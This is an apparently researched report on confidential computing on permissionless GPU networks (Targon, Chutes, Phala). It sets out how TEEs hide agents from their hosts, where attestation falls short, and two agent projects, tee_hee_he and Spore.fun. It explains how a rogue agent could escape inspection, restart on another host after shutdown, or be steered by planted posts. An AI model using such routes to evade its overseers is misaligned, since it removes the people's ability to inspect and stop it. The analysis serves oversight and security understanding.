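# Confidential computing on permissionless networks: hosts that cannot see what they run

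## How a computer can run a program its owner cannot read

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that let a computer run a program while keeping the program's memory unreadable to whoever controls the computer. Chipmakers developed it for cloud customers who hesitated to process sensitive data on somebody else's machines, and several decentralized computing networks have since adopted it. On these networks, almost anyone can offer a machine for rent or rent one, often to run a language model or an agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or payments). The owner of a machine may therefore have no way to read the agent running on it.

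The host is the physical machine that runs someone else's program, and the operator is the person or firm that controls the host.

### An ordinary rented server

Encryption has long protected data stored on disks or sent across networks. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor has to work on readable data, and on an ordinary server that data is also readable in memory.

Customers usually rent a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others, or a container, a lighter package that shares the host's own operating system. The physical computer's operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates the virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), notes that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual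 machines without restriction. Containers give no better protection. According to Lium's *Pod Security*, a help page from a market for rented GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI), the owner of an ordinary machine can read every file in a customer's container, read passwords passed in as settings, pull keys out of memory, watch unencrypted traffic, and replace the software. In a newer version of the page, Lium tells customers never to put wallet keys on such a machine. Lium forbids its providers to look inside customers' containers, and customers can report suspected violations through its official Discord support.

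Operators also use this access to catch malicious software. Google Cloud runs a service that scans the memory of running virtual machines from the hypervisor, looking for cryptocurrency miners and for rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. It scans each machine once at creation and then every 30 minutes. At least once a day, it also copies each machine's disk and searches the copy for known malware. The customer installs nothing, and malware inside the virtual machine has a hard time evading a scanner that runs outside it.

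### Memory the operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, should be unable to read or change. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders, including the hardware's owner, from viewing or altering data in use and from altering the running code. Keeping the code itself secret is optional under this definition.

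Much of the protection comes from memory encryption. The processor fetches encrypted data from the memory chips and decrypts it with a key that belongs to this one program. The program works on the readable data inside the processor, which encrypts the results before sending them back to the memory chips. An operator who copies the entire contents of those chips gets only ciphertext, and the keys stay in hardware, where even the most privileged software cannot read them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, adds that a trusted execution environment (TEE) disables breakpoints, traces and the other debugging aids that an administrator could otherwise use to follow a program as it runs.

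A TEE can protect either a single program or a whole virtual machine. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects a single program. The developer puts the sensitive part of the software inside the enclave and leaves the rest outside to deal with the operating system. This keeps the trusted part small enough to review, but the rewriting is laborious, heavy data traffic slows the program down, and SGX doesn't support GPUs. A confidential virtual machine, as in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protects an entire guest operating system and the programs on it with its own encryption key. Existing programs run in it unchanged, but the customer has to trust a complete operating system inside the protected memory, and that system was written on the assumption that the hardware beneath it can be trusted. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes what a misbehaving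 host can try against such a guest, such as giving it the wrong time or poor random numbers.

### One program, from upload to running

Suppose a customer has written a small program that pays invoices from a cryptocurrency wallet. The program needs the wallet's private key, a secret number that anyone who copies it can use to empty the wallet. The customer wants to run the program in a confidential virtual machine on a stranger's host.

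The customer packs the program and an operating system into one file, an image, and sends it to the operator. The operator can read this file because, as ANSSI explains, the processor needs readable code to start from. The customer therefore has to leave out the wallet key and any code they would rather hide. A small readable starter in the image can fetch that code in encrypted form once it is running, so the image need not reveal much about what the machine ends up doing.

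Next the host copies the image into memory and hands it to the TEE, which computes a hash of it called the measurement. The hash is a short string that changes if even one letter of the image changes. If the operator had added a line that sends the wallet key to someone else, the program would still start, but its measurement would be different.

The measurement covers only what was in memory at the start, not code that the machine loads afterwards. A careful customer therefore writes each stage to check the next before starting it, up to the program itself. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let a customer verify the whole chain, although customers with direct access to the hardware could build one.

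Once the program is running, but before it has any money to spend, it generates a fresh pair of cryptographic keys inside the TEE. It keeps the private key and requests a quote from the processor. The quote is a signed document that contains the measurement, details of the processor and its firmware, and the program's public key. It is signed with the attestation key, a secret inside the machine, which a chain of certificates connects to Intel or AMD. The quote proves to somebody far away that a program with a given measurement is running in a genuine TEE, and this proof is called attestation. Including the public key makes the quote useless to anyone who copies it and presents it from an unprotected machine, because they would also need the matching private key, which never left the TEE.

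The wallet key itself sits elsewhere, in a key management service, which releases secrets to a program only after checking its attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the exchange for the key that decrypts an AI model, and for a wallet it runs the same way:

1. The program opens an encrypted connection to the service and sends its quote.
2. The service checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware version, and compares the measurement with the one the customer approved.
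3. If everything matches, the service encrypts the wallet key with the public key from the quote and sends it back.
4. The reply passes through the operator's own network equipment as ciphertext. The program decrypts it inside the TEE and pays its first invoice.

This process can run without a human present, and the operator never holds the secret, provided that someone else runs the key management service. An operator who runs that service can bypass the release rule and take the key directly. The measurement identifies a program but does not describe it. Outsiders can tell which program it refers to only if somebody publishes the source code and a build process that produces the same file every time. They can then compute the hash themselves and compare it with the measurement.

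### Why a large model needs a protected GPU

A wallet program fits inside a protected CPU, but a large language model does not, because its arithmetic runs on GPUs. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's system by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, explains that a GPU can only compute on weights that are readable in its own memory, and that the connection over which they arrive is open to anyone who controls the host. A confidential virtual machine with an ordinary GPU attached would therefore protect the weights in the machine's memory but expose them on their way to the GPU.

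Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, introduced with the Hopper generation of chips (the H100), extends the protection to the graphics card. It requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. At startup, the Nvidia driver inside that virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for the different kinds of traffic between them. Encrypted data then passes through a staging area in ordinary memory, and the GPU decrypts it into a protected region that the host cannot address. The GPU also has its own attestation, based on an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. According to Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, a proposal from an open market for computing power, attestation for customers' AI work therefore has to cover the CPU, the GPU and the interface between them.

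Gu and colleagues tested some of this on an H100. Acting as a hostile administrator, they read all of the more than four million addresses through which a host normally controls the card. With protection off, 7.94% returned actual values, compared with 0.02% with it on. Nvidia has not documented the purpose of those remaining 1,042 addresses. They also found that the GPU's command channel encrypts the commands but leaves most of the metadata around them readable, so a host can follow which calls are in progress and might be able to reorder or repeat some. None of this exposed a model's weights, but it shows that outsiders have to work out much of the system by experiment because most of Nvidia's firmware is closed.

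*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) identifies two further gaps in the H100. Data is unencrypted both in its memory chips and on the fast links between GPUs. The first gap is hard to exploit because the memory sits inside the chip package, and an attacker who opens the package will probably destroy it. The second matters more for large models, which rarely fit on one card. A model of 397 billion weights at one byte each needs about 397 gigabytes, more than the 366 that two of Nvidia's newer B200 cards offer together. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts the links and, according to the same paper, the memory too.

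Speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same eight B200 GPUs with protection on and off. Well-configured confidential machines lost about 1 to 3% of their throughput when answering requests and 10 to 13% when training. Some losses reached 30 to 40%, which the researchers attribute to avoidable software settings or to workloads with long inputs and short answers. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured the slowdown without testing whether the protection works.

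### Networks that anyone may join

Anyone can join a permissionless network, as an operator or a customer, without approval by a central party. An operator connects a machine and earns fees, and a customer pays and uploads a program. No central party checks whether the operator is honest or the program is harmless. A network can be open to everyone in this way and still have all its machines in one company's data centers.

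Permissionless networks had reason to want TEEs because their operators lack the reputation that leads customers to trust a large cloud company. Akash Network's *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* says that Amazon's employees could inspect a customer's application, but customers trust them not to because of the brand. Akash had tried to create similar trust by accrediting its providers, and it proposed TEEs to strengthen that trust. It now offers confidential machines on AMD and Intel hardware as an experimental feature and advertises that they remove the need to trust the operator at all. Targon, another network, likewise says it can enforce trust in its protocol "rather than relying on operator reputation".

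The case was stronger still for AI. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, Lee, António and Khan (2024) described Atoma, a network that operators, model owners and users could all join without permission. They pointed out that some operators would answer to no regulator, have no reputation to protect, and might find a stolen model worth more than their fees. They found purely mathematical alternatives far too slow. One leading method could prove that a computation was correct, but needed 15 minutes for a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. An answer of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) would have taken at least 25 hours, and the operator would still have seen the user's data. TEEs ran unmodified software at close to normal speed. That was a fair reason to choose them in 2024, and later measurements of overhead on Blackwell have strengthened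 it.

### Hidden, genuine, and in safe hands

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a TEE-based blockchain, distinguishes three guarantees. Claims that a TEE removes the need to trust the operator treat these guarantees as one.

- The program is hidden. Memory encryption and isolation keep the operator from reading it while it runs.
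- The program is the one claimed. Measurement and attestation show a remote party which software started, and on what kind of processor.
- The machine is in safe hands. Somebody identifiable has physical custody of it and protects it from tampering.

Chipmakers' attestation quotes contain the processor's model, its firmware version and the hash of the software, but not whose building the processor is in. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) makes the same observation about confidential virtual machines in general. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that its confidential machines start with. Anyone with a suitable Intel server can run that firmware in a basement and produce a quote that looks exactly like one from a Google data center.

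The server's location would not matter if a TEE could resist attacks by the server's owner. The documents differ on whether TEEs are meant to resist physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium included some simple ones, such as listening in on the wires between processor and memory, among those that confidential computing should address. Three years later, ANSSI found that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. The vendors' position is the one that matters to customers because it determines what the vendors will fix. In 2025, researchers with physical access and about $1,000 of equipment extracted attestation keys from Intel servers. ANSSI advises anyone who considers the provider potentially hostile to use a trusted provider or their own hardware instead, which is the opposite of what a permissionless network invites its customers to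 do. Some networks have since begun to supply the third guarantee themselves through custody endorsements, which are signed or witnessed statements of who physically holds a machine.

More than one party may hold the server. Flashbots, a research company that works on blockchains, distinguishes the host manager, who runs the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software, from the hardware provider, who owns the server and the building. Memory encryption is meant to protect against the host manager, while custody, or who has physical possession of the server, concerns the hardware provider. A large cloud company usually fills both roles, and on an open network one person with a server at home may fill both.

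### What the operator keeps

Even with a perfect TEE, the operator can see and do a lot. The table compares an ordinary rented machine with a confidential virtual machine whose protections hold and whose owner has set it up carefully.

| | Ordinary rented machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Operator reads everything, including keys and the list of running processes | Operator gets ciphertext |
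| Disk | Operator reads and copies all files, unless the customer holds the only key elsewhere | Operator reads the starting image, and gets ciphertext for whatever the program encrypts before storing |
| Program | Operator can replace or alter it | Operator can alter it before the start, but the measurement then differs |
| Network traffic | Operator sees destinations, timing and volume, and can read the contents with keys taken from memory | Operator sees destinations, timing and volume; contents stay hidden if the program encrypts them inside the TEE |
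| Resource use | Operator sees processor time and memory for each process | Operator sees totals for the whole machine |
| Payment | Operator sees whatever the network discloses about the payer | The same |
| Power switch | Operator can pause, disconnect, delete or refuse to start the machine | The same |

The entries for disk and traffic depend on what the customer encrypts. Memory encryption covers only the protected memory, and Reshetova and Bilbao stress that the host fully controls data passing between the guest and any disk or network card. If a program writes its log file unencrypted, the operator can read it.

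The power switch works the same in both columns by design. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared the threat models of four vendors' technologies, and all four leave out denial of service against the guest. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the operator can still power the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch it. However, the operator has lost most of the information it would use to decide whether to do so.

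### Recognition, inspection and theft

Running an AI agent on such a machine raises three questions. The first is whether the operator can recognize a harmful agent. Google Cloud, for example, does not support its scanner on confidential virtual machines because the scanner cannot read their memory. An operator on an open network has only the information in the right-hand column of the table, and by that information a rogue agent, one that acts outside the control of anyone responsible for it, may look much like a busy customer.

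Outsiders can ask for an attestation quote, but they learn little from it about software whose source is unpublished or code loaded after launch. The operator of a host can stop the agent running there. If a key management service holds the agent's keys, however, a second host with the right measurement can obtain them and continue running the agent.

A dishonest host might be able to steal the agent's wallet keys and weights. The host owns the machine that holds them and can physically open it, and the makers of its security protections do not promise that these will withstand physical tampering.

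## Renting confidential machines from strangers: Targon, Chutes and Phala

Targon, Chutes and Phala rent out confidential machines in late 2026. Customers open an account with a company and rarely deal with the stranger who owns the host. The company usually prepares or signs the software, decides which hosts qualify, and can remove a customer's program.

Targon and Chutes run on Bittensor, a blockchain divided into subnets that each reward one kind of work with cryptocurrency. Operators, whom Bittensor calls miners, do the work. Validators check it and report scores to the blockchain, which pays the operators accordingly.

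### What it takes to become an operator

An operator joins a subnet by registering a cryptographic key and paying a fee in TAO, Bittensor's currency, without having to give a name. Under the default rules in Bittensor's *Mining*, the fee rises by 26% with each registration and halves about every 72 minutes, between limits of 0.0005 and 100 TAO. At about $215 per TAO, the rate in a sample from Targon's setup guide, those limits are about 11 cents and $21,500. A subnet normally has 256 places. When it is full, each newcomer replaces whoever earns least, except that new arrivals are protected for about 14 hours.

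The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the fee. Targon's sample terms for GPU hosts require at least eight recent Nvidia cards and a processor that supports TDX. Chutes asks for servers with their own fixed internet addresses, plus a separate machine to manage them. Even so, Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) calls the network's operators "anonymous and permissionless", and Targon assumes the same of its own.

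According to TAO Daily's *How Targon Supply Portal Could Reshape How Compute Gets Monetized*, a data center can also join Targon by submitting a profile of its hardware; Targon's company then handles the blockchain side, and the data center receives weekly payments in ordinary money.

### Targon: an encrypted machine on a stranger's server

Manifold Labs, a Texas company, runs Targon as Bittensor's subnet 4. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Targon deploys a confidential virtual machine on a host it does not trust. Manifold and Intel employees wrote the paper, so its security claims are the vendors' own.

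The operator first asks Manifold's image service for a machine. The service copies a standard Ubuntu system with Nvidia's drivers already installed and encrypts the copy with a random key unique to that machine. It also calculates the measurement the unaltered copy will produce at startup. It stores the key and the expected measurement in a key broker, a service that manages disk keys. The operator then downloads the encrypted disk, along with firmware and a script for starting it.

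When the operator starts the machine, only a small startup system can run, because the main disk is still locked. An attestation program there gets a quote from the processor and sends it to the broker. The broker forwards the quote to Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks whether quotes are genuine. If Intel confirms the quote and the measurement matches the stored one, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this program can decrypt. The program then unlocks the disk and Ubuntu starts. If the operator had altered the kernel to copy customers' data, the measurement would not match and the disk would stay locked.

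The broker also records the IP address from which the machine first attested and refuses later requests from any other address. This is meant to stop an operator from running a copy of the disk on another server. An honest operator whose address changes also loses the machine and has to request a new one.

About every 72 minutes, a validator checks the running machine again by sending it a random number. The machine must return a new quote containing that number and a report from its GPUs, so an old quote will not pass. Patidar and colleagues write that the validators have no access to Intel's service, so they pass each quote to Targon's broker, which decides whether the machine may take work. This casts doubt on their claim that spreading the checks across validators keeps any single party from manipulating the results. The paper lists operators and validators as untrusted and Intel and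 Nvidia as trusted. Manifold is on neither list, although it builds the disk and controls the release of the key.

Approved machines join a private network, where Manifold places customers' programs using Kubernetes, common software for distributing containers across many computers. If a machine fails a check or goes offline, Kubernetes restarts its programs on another approved machine. An operator who suspects an agent and shuts down the machine may therefore only cause the agent to restart on someone else's server.

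Manifold has since reduced the operator's role further. Targon's *SN4 Mining Setup* now tells operators to install TargonOS, a signed operating system that erases the server's disks, attests at every start and launches Targon's services automatically. The installer gets its software only from Targon's release server.

Customers manage their machines through a dashboard. According to Targon's *Virtual Machines*, a guide to a product still in beta, they can choose a ready-made system, log in remotely and install whatever they like. The image Manifold measured does not include the software they install. The guide lists the A100 among its confidential GPUs, although Nvidia introduced GPU confidential computing a generation later. Customers can also rent containers. Targon's *Rentals* says they enter the image, commands and settings in the dashboard and log in through Targon's own gateway, so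 the company receives all of those details. Patidar and colleagues say these rentals also run inside attested machines, but Targon's current product page promises confidentiality only for virtual machines and warns that its bare-metal servers have none.

Targon's *Terms of Service* (2025) allows Manifold to end a customer's access without notice for conduct it considers harmful or against its rules. Manifold also holds personal data, which Targon's *Privacy Policy* allows it to share with payment processors and in response to legal requests.

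### Chutes: measured boot and a protected link to the GPU

Chutes, on subnet 64, sells answers from AI models and also runs programs that customers write, which it calls chutes. It relies on measured boot, in which the processor records each piece of software used to start the machine. According to Chutes' *Security/Integrity*, Intel's TDX software hashes the firmware, bootloader and kernel during startup and stores the results in special registers.

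Agar explains in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* how Chutes uses that record. The main disk is encrypted, and a small startup program can open it only with a passphrase that Chutes holds. The processor measures this startup program too. Chutes sends the passphrase if the quote contains the expected values. It checks attestation again when the operator adds the server to the network and each time the server receives a program.

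Measured boot does not protect data on its way to the GPU. For that, Chutes uses Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode on servers with Hopper chips, named after the connection between processor and GPU. This mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential machine. Data is encrypted as it passes through ordinary memory to the GPUs, and firewalls in each GPU keep the host and the other GPUs out of its protected region. Traffic between the GPUs on these servers is not encrypted. Agar, an engineer at Chutes, accepts this because no software on the host can reach those links, so an attacker would have to attach a probe to the circuit board. Nvidia does not promise protection against such an attack, and an anonymous operator with physical access to the server could at least try it.

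In mid-2026 Chutes added its first servers with B200 and B300 chips, which encrypt the direct links between chips. It also uses RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have no direct links, so all traffic between them takes the slower encrypted route through ordinary memory. Agar found this route too slow for splitting a model across cards.

Chutes also prevents operators from opening a command line inside a running container or reading the logs of a private program. They can read a public program's startup logs until the program begins serving users. Each server is its own Kubernetes cluster. Agar rejected a single cluster joined by a private network, which is how Targon works, because one compromised machine might then reach programs on the others.

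Confidential hosts at Chutes accept only images that the company has built and signed. *Security/Integrity* claims that a chute which secretly logs users' prompts would therefore never run. That is a fair claim about an operator who tampers with somebody else's program, but it does not cover a customer who submits a malicious program. Chutes builds and signs customers' code, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) state that it does not review or audit what they deploy, so a harmful agent would have a valid signature. Chutes blocks outgoing traffic by default, but the owner of a chute can allow it, and an agent that browses the web or makes payments would need it.

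Users must trust Chutes with a good deal, including the disk passphrase, the signing key and the list of accepted measurements. Agar leaves this out in arguing that the remaining trust lies with the chipmakers. The code is public, but when Agar wrote, Chutes did not yet offer reproducible builds, so outsiders could not confirm that the public code produces the measurements on the list. Chutes also runs the only validator in its default configuration for operators, and hopes other validators will delegate to it instead of running their own.

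Chutes customers must be adults and give accurate account details. They can pay by card through Stripe or in TAO. Chutes can suspend their accounts and delete their programs, and it relays their requests to the models. Chutes' *End to end encrypted AI inference with post quantum cryptography* describes an optional mode in which the customer's computer encrypts each prompt and only the confidential machine decrypts it, so Chutes relays ciphertext it cannot read.

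Part of the catalog has no such protection. In mid-2026, Agar announced in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that Chutes had moved all its active chutes into TEEs. But on November 8, Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute* listed only 10 of 18 models as confidential. Outside companies may serve the other eight on their own hardware, and a customer who lets Chutes choose the model automatically may get one of them.

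### Phala and dstack: keys for ordinary containers

Phala's front page advertises confidential machines, GPUs and private language models for rent. It shows Google and AWS beside Phala's own name, apparently as places where the machines can run. The page has no sign-up for people who want to offer a server, whereas Targon and Chutes let operators join without approval, though their customers depend on accounts the companies can close.

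Phala's machines use dstack, open-source software for running ordinary containers in confidential machines. A customer can use an existing Docker Compose file, which lists an application's containers and their settings. Experimenters have used Phala to run autonomous agents this way.

*Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on Flashbots' forum, describes dstack's three main parts. The operating system starts inside the confidential machine and runs the containers. The key management service gives applications their keys, and the gateway connects the applications to visitors from the internet. The key management service runs in its own TEEs and takes instructions from smart contracts, which are programs on a publicly readable blockchain.

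One contract lists the approved measurements for the key service and a quote from the first machine that generated its keys. Another holds the hash of the customer's application. When the application starts, the key service checks the application's quote against that hash and generates a key and certificate only if the check passes. The application presents the certificate to the gateway, which can then send it visitors. Visitors can ask the application for a quote, but most will rely on the gateway's check.

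Targon ties a disk key to one internet address. The dstack check, as the walkthrough describes it, doesn't tie keys to an address, so an identical copy of an agent on another host could still get the agent's keys after the first host was switched off.

Reproducible builds are hard to achieve for complex software, so dstack can instead build the application inside a confidential machine from an exact version of the source. A quote can then attest to the build. According to the walkthrough, this does not show whether the code is any good.

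The threat model treats developers, administrators and operators as possible attackers. Updating the key service takes approval from several people holding separate keys, so a dishonest employee could replace it only with the help of enough other keyholders. Whoever runs the gateway can block visitors who reach an application through it, but not connections the application makes itself. The walkthrough excludes attacks on the hardware, which is a serious omission because researchers have got dstack to accept a forged attestation.

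### What confidentiality costs

In November 2026, Phala charged from $4.40 an hour for an H200 GPU with protection switched on and from $8.20 for the newer B300. Together AI's *NVIDIA H200 Pricing & Specs*, from a more conventional cloud company, listed an H200 in July at $5.99 on demand, or $3.99 with a three-to-six-month reservation. That comparison shows no obvious premium for confidentiality. Targon's customer prices change with its inventory, but the sample in its setup guide sets a target payment to operators of $2.90 an hour per H200, with a maximum of $3.50. For a B200, the target is $4.20 and the maximum is $6.50. Chutes charges by the token, by the request or for computing time.

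Renting one H200 from Phala costs about $3,200 a month. Many agents would not need one, because they can run on a cheap processor and send their prompts to a model hosted elsewhere. Phala sells confidential access to GLM 5.3 Flash at 15 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Chutes is developing confidential machines without GPUs for agents, but Agar described two unsolved problems with them in mid-2026. An operator might redirect a customer's login to an unprotected machine, and private data might leak into logs that the host can read.

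### How much ordinary operators look

Confidential machines prevent operators from reading customers' programs. How much this reduces safety depends on how much operators read those programs before.

Operators certainly had access to what they ran. Bittensor warns that requests pass through operators and validators with "no confidentiality guarantee", and Chutes concedes that its ordinary containers do not protect a program's memory from anyone who fully controls the host. But there is little sign that operators used this access to look for harmful programs. On Chutes, a script called Gepetto selects which programs a host takes on. Chutes urges operators to tune it for more computing time, which determines their pay, and the process doesn't require anyone to know what a program does.

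An operator who wanted to look inside a container would face the network's own defenses. Even outside TEEs, Chutes installs software that deliberately crashes when somebody tries to enter a container, and it removes operators who fail its integrity checks. Lium, the GPU market that forbids its providers to look inside customers' containers, also penalizes interruptions, so cutting off a customer on suspicion could be expensive. According to Lium's *Provider Quickstart*, a provider whose "Secure" machine drops a rental owes 24 hours of its price, or about $365 for eight H100s at $2 an hour each.

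Operators of ordinary markets may not know their customers any better. Vast.ai, a GPU market, asks customers for a verified e-mail address and a payment by card or cryptocurrency, according to the guide *Sign up and rent your first GPU*.

This evidence concerns rules and incentives, so it cannot show how often operators have opened a container. Some may have done so to steal and kept it secret. Still, the evidence suggests that routine inspection for safety was rare. A customer who moves from Google to an ordinary decentralized host has probably already escaped scans like Google's half-hourly memory scans, even without encryption, so those scans are the wrong baseline for these networks.

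The more serious loss is the ability to inspect a machine after something has gone wrong. If a company traced an attack to an ordinary rented server and contacted its operator, the operator could copy the memory and disk and might find the agent's instructions, its wallet keys and the addresses of other machines it uses. The operator of a confidential host could do little more than hand over traffic records and switch the machine off. Confidential hosts also hinder research. Anyone can become an operator on a permissionless network, so a researcher could join an ordinary one to study what customers run, although this would break its rules. If the machine had a working TEE, the researcher would see only ciphertext.

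Some of the power that hosts lose when they cannot see what they run could move to the companies between hosts and customers. Chutes could examine customers' code when it builds their images, before the code enters a confidential machine, but it chooses not to. Manifold has less to examine on its virtual machines, because customers can install an agent after the machine has started.

Running a language model confidentially may remove safety checks that were actually taking place. The outside companies that serve Chutes' standard models may run their own safety systems, which can block a request or flag it for review. Chutes says it does not review prompts or answers in advance on any model, and it could not do so on its own servers when a customer combines a confidential model with end-to-end encryption.

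## tee_hee_he and Spore.fun: agents placed in confidential machines

Customers of these networks rarely announce what they run, but two projects did because they wanted to show the public that nobody could interfere with their agents. In October 2024, people from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project at Flashbots, launched tee_hee_he, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Two months later, Phala's team launched Spore.fun, whose agents had to raise money to keep running and could create new agents if they raised enough. Both projects used TEEs to keep the hosts out, but other people could still influence the agents or shut them down.

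### An account that only a program could log in to

Truth Terminal, a popular AI account on X at the time, depended on a human who held its password. In its launch post for tee_hee_he, Nous Research pointed out that followers of such an account cannot tell whether the model or the human wrote each post. Even if the human promised to forget the password, nobody could check that.

The developers therefore had a program take the account away from them:

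1. They gave their login details for an e-mail account and an X account to a program running in a TEE.
2. The program checked that the e-mail account had no recovery options. It then replaced the password with a new one that it generated inside the TEE.
3. It logged in to X through an automated browser and changed that password too. It made the e-mail account the contact address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
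4. It obtained an access token, which lets software post through X's official interface, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

Each thing the program removed could have let the developers back in. They could have used a linked phone number to reset the password, or an open session to post without it. They chose the e-mail provider Cock.li because its accounts don't require a recovery address. The wallet was simpler because the program could generate the private key inside the TEE and never release it.

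Immediately after changing the password, the program requested a quote containing the X account's name. The published code requests this quote only after taking over the account, so a valid quote with that name and the right measurement shows that the takeover happened. Anyone can read the code to check that it does not reveal the new password.

The code kept the password secret for only seven days, then printed the login details to a log that the human administrator could read, so that people could recover the account or pass it to another AI agent. During those seven days, the developers could stop the agent by shutting down its one machine, but that would not have given them access to the account. If the agent had posted a libel on the second day, they could have prevented further posts, but only X could have removed the libel.

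### What the quote proved

For tee_hee_he, attestation ruled out the simplest deception, in which a developer logs in to X and types a post.

It did not prove that a language model had written the posts, because the model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to process them faithfully. Somebody at OpenRouter, or at the company running the model, could in principle have written the answers by hand without affecting the quote. The arrangement also made the agent much less private than its machine, since the host saw only ciphertext but the model's supplier received the prompts in readable form.

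The agent's "exclusive" ownership of its X account excluded the developers but not the companies that provided the account and its email. X controls every account on its systems, and whoever ran Cock.li's servers could presumably have opened the agent's mailbox and used it to reset the X password.

Checking the quote was also harder than the launch post suggested. According to Phala's instructions, outsiders could not yet rebuild the operating system exactly from its source code and had to inspect the finished image. The developers also could not publish the complete startup settings file, because it contained API keys, the passwords that let a program use services such as OpenRouter. Phala offered a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove something about a file without revealing it. Its sample proof checked the line that names the program but not the other hidden settings.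 That is less than the "full supply chain" Phala said anyone could verify.

A quote also does not show how an agent will behave. The measurement identified code that requested text from a model and posted the output, and the same code could have posted a poem or a fraudulent investment tip. Thirty-four minutes after the developers announced the agent on launch day, somebody created a coin called $TEE, which soon had a paper value of $45 million. Phala wrote that the coin had nothing to do with the agent or its developers, and that the attestation made this easy to verify. Attestation can help show that the agent's code does not issue coins, but it cannot show who created or bought $TEE.

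The agent was due to release its password on November 5, 2024. The write-ups by Nous Research and Phala describe the launch but not what happened to the account afterwards. The original attestation quote would still pass every check today, although a human could have been writing the posts since that date. To prove that no human was, a program would have to take over the account again and produce a new quote.

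### Spore.fun and its thirteen descendants

Spore.fun opened on December 25, 2024, with the rule that only AI may create AI. Its agents ran on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. Each agent began by issuing a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and posted on X to attract buyers. Each agent used its own wallet to pay Phala for computing.

An agent could reproduce once its coin's fully diluted valuation (the coin's price multiplied by the maximum number of coins) reached $500,000. The software then copied the agent's settings with some random changes, created a wallet for the child and issued its coin. An agent that did not reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common treasury.

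For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong studied the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, of which 16,268 were replies to other accounts. They also traced the agents' coins and payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. They thank Phala's staff for supplying data on the agents. Outsiders can use blockchain records to check where money went, but the account of what the developers did to the software relies largely on what the developers themselves said.

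The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, all thirteen descendants were dead and only the original agent was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000. That balance would pay for about three years of continuous use of an H200 GPU at Phala's November 2026 price, provided the cryptocurrency kept its value.

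The project's rules allowed humans only to watch, but the agents needed a lot of help. Automated traders known as snipers ruined the first launches by watching the wallets that financed new coins and buying up the supply the moment a coin appeared. The developers responded with a patch that spread an agent's money over seven possible coins and kept the one the snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this looked like a planned scam. The developers then wrote another version, which abandoned any coin with suspicious early purchases and published a coin's address only when its buyers looked genuine.

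Strangers could also change what the agents posted. The agents saved the replies and mentions they received on X and drew on them when writing later posts, so people who repeated an insult often enough could get an agent to repeat it. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents. One developer, identified as P5, recalled that attackers had filled an agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. The TEE was meant to stop the host from altering the agent's memory, but the program accepted text from anyone with an X account.

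Adam and Eve show how much this text mattered. They started with identical code, but after about two weeks on X they responded differently when a developer proposed letting the community help design their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate histories and the randomness of language models, and caution against reading it as intention. An outsider who had verified both agents' code could not have predicted their answers.

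What happened to Spore.fun after May 2025 is unclear. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) still describes its agents in the present tense, but cites the earlier study as evidence.

### Who could still stop the agents

The developers had the most direct control. tee_hee_he's developers could unplug the machine, and could probably also cancel the API keys in the startup settings. Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun's developers could end any agent at will with a kill switch.

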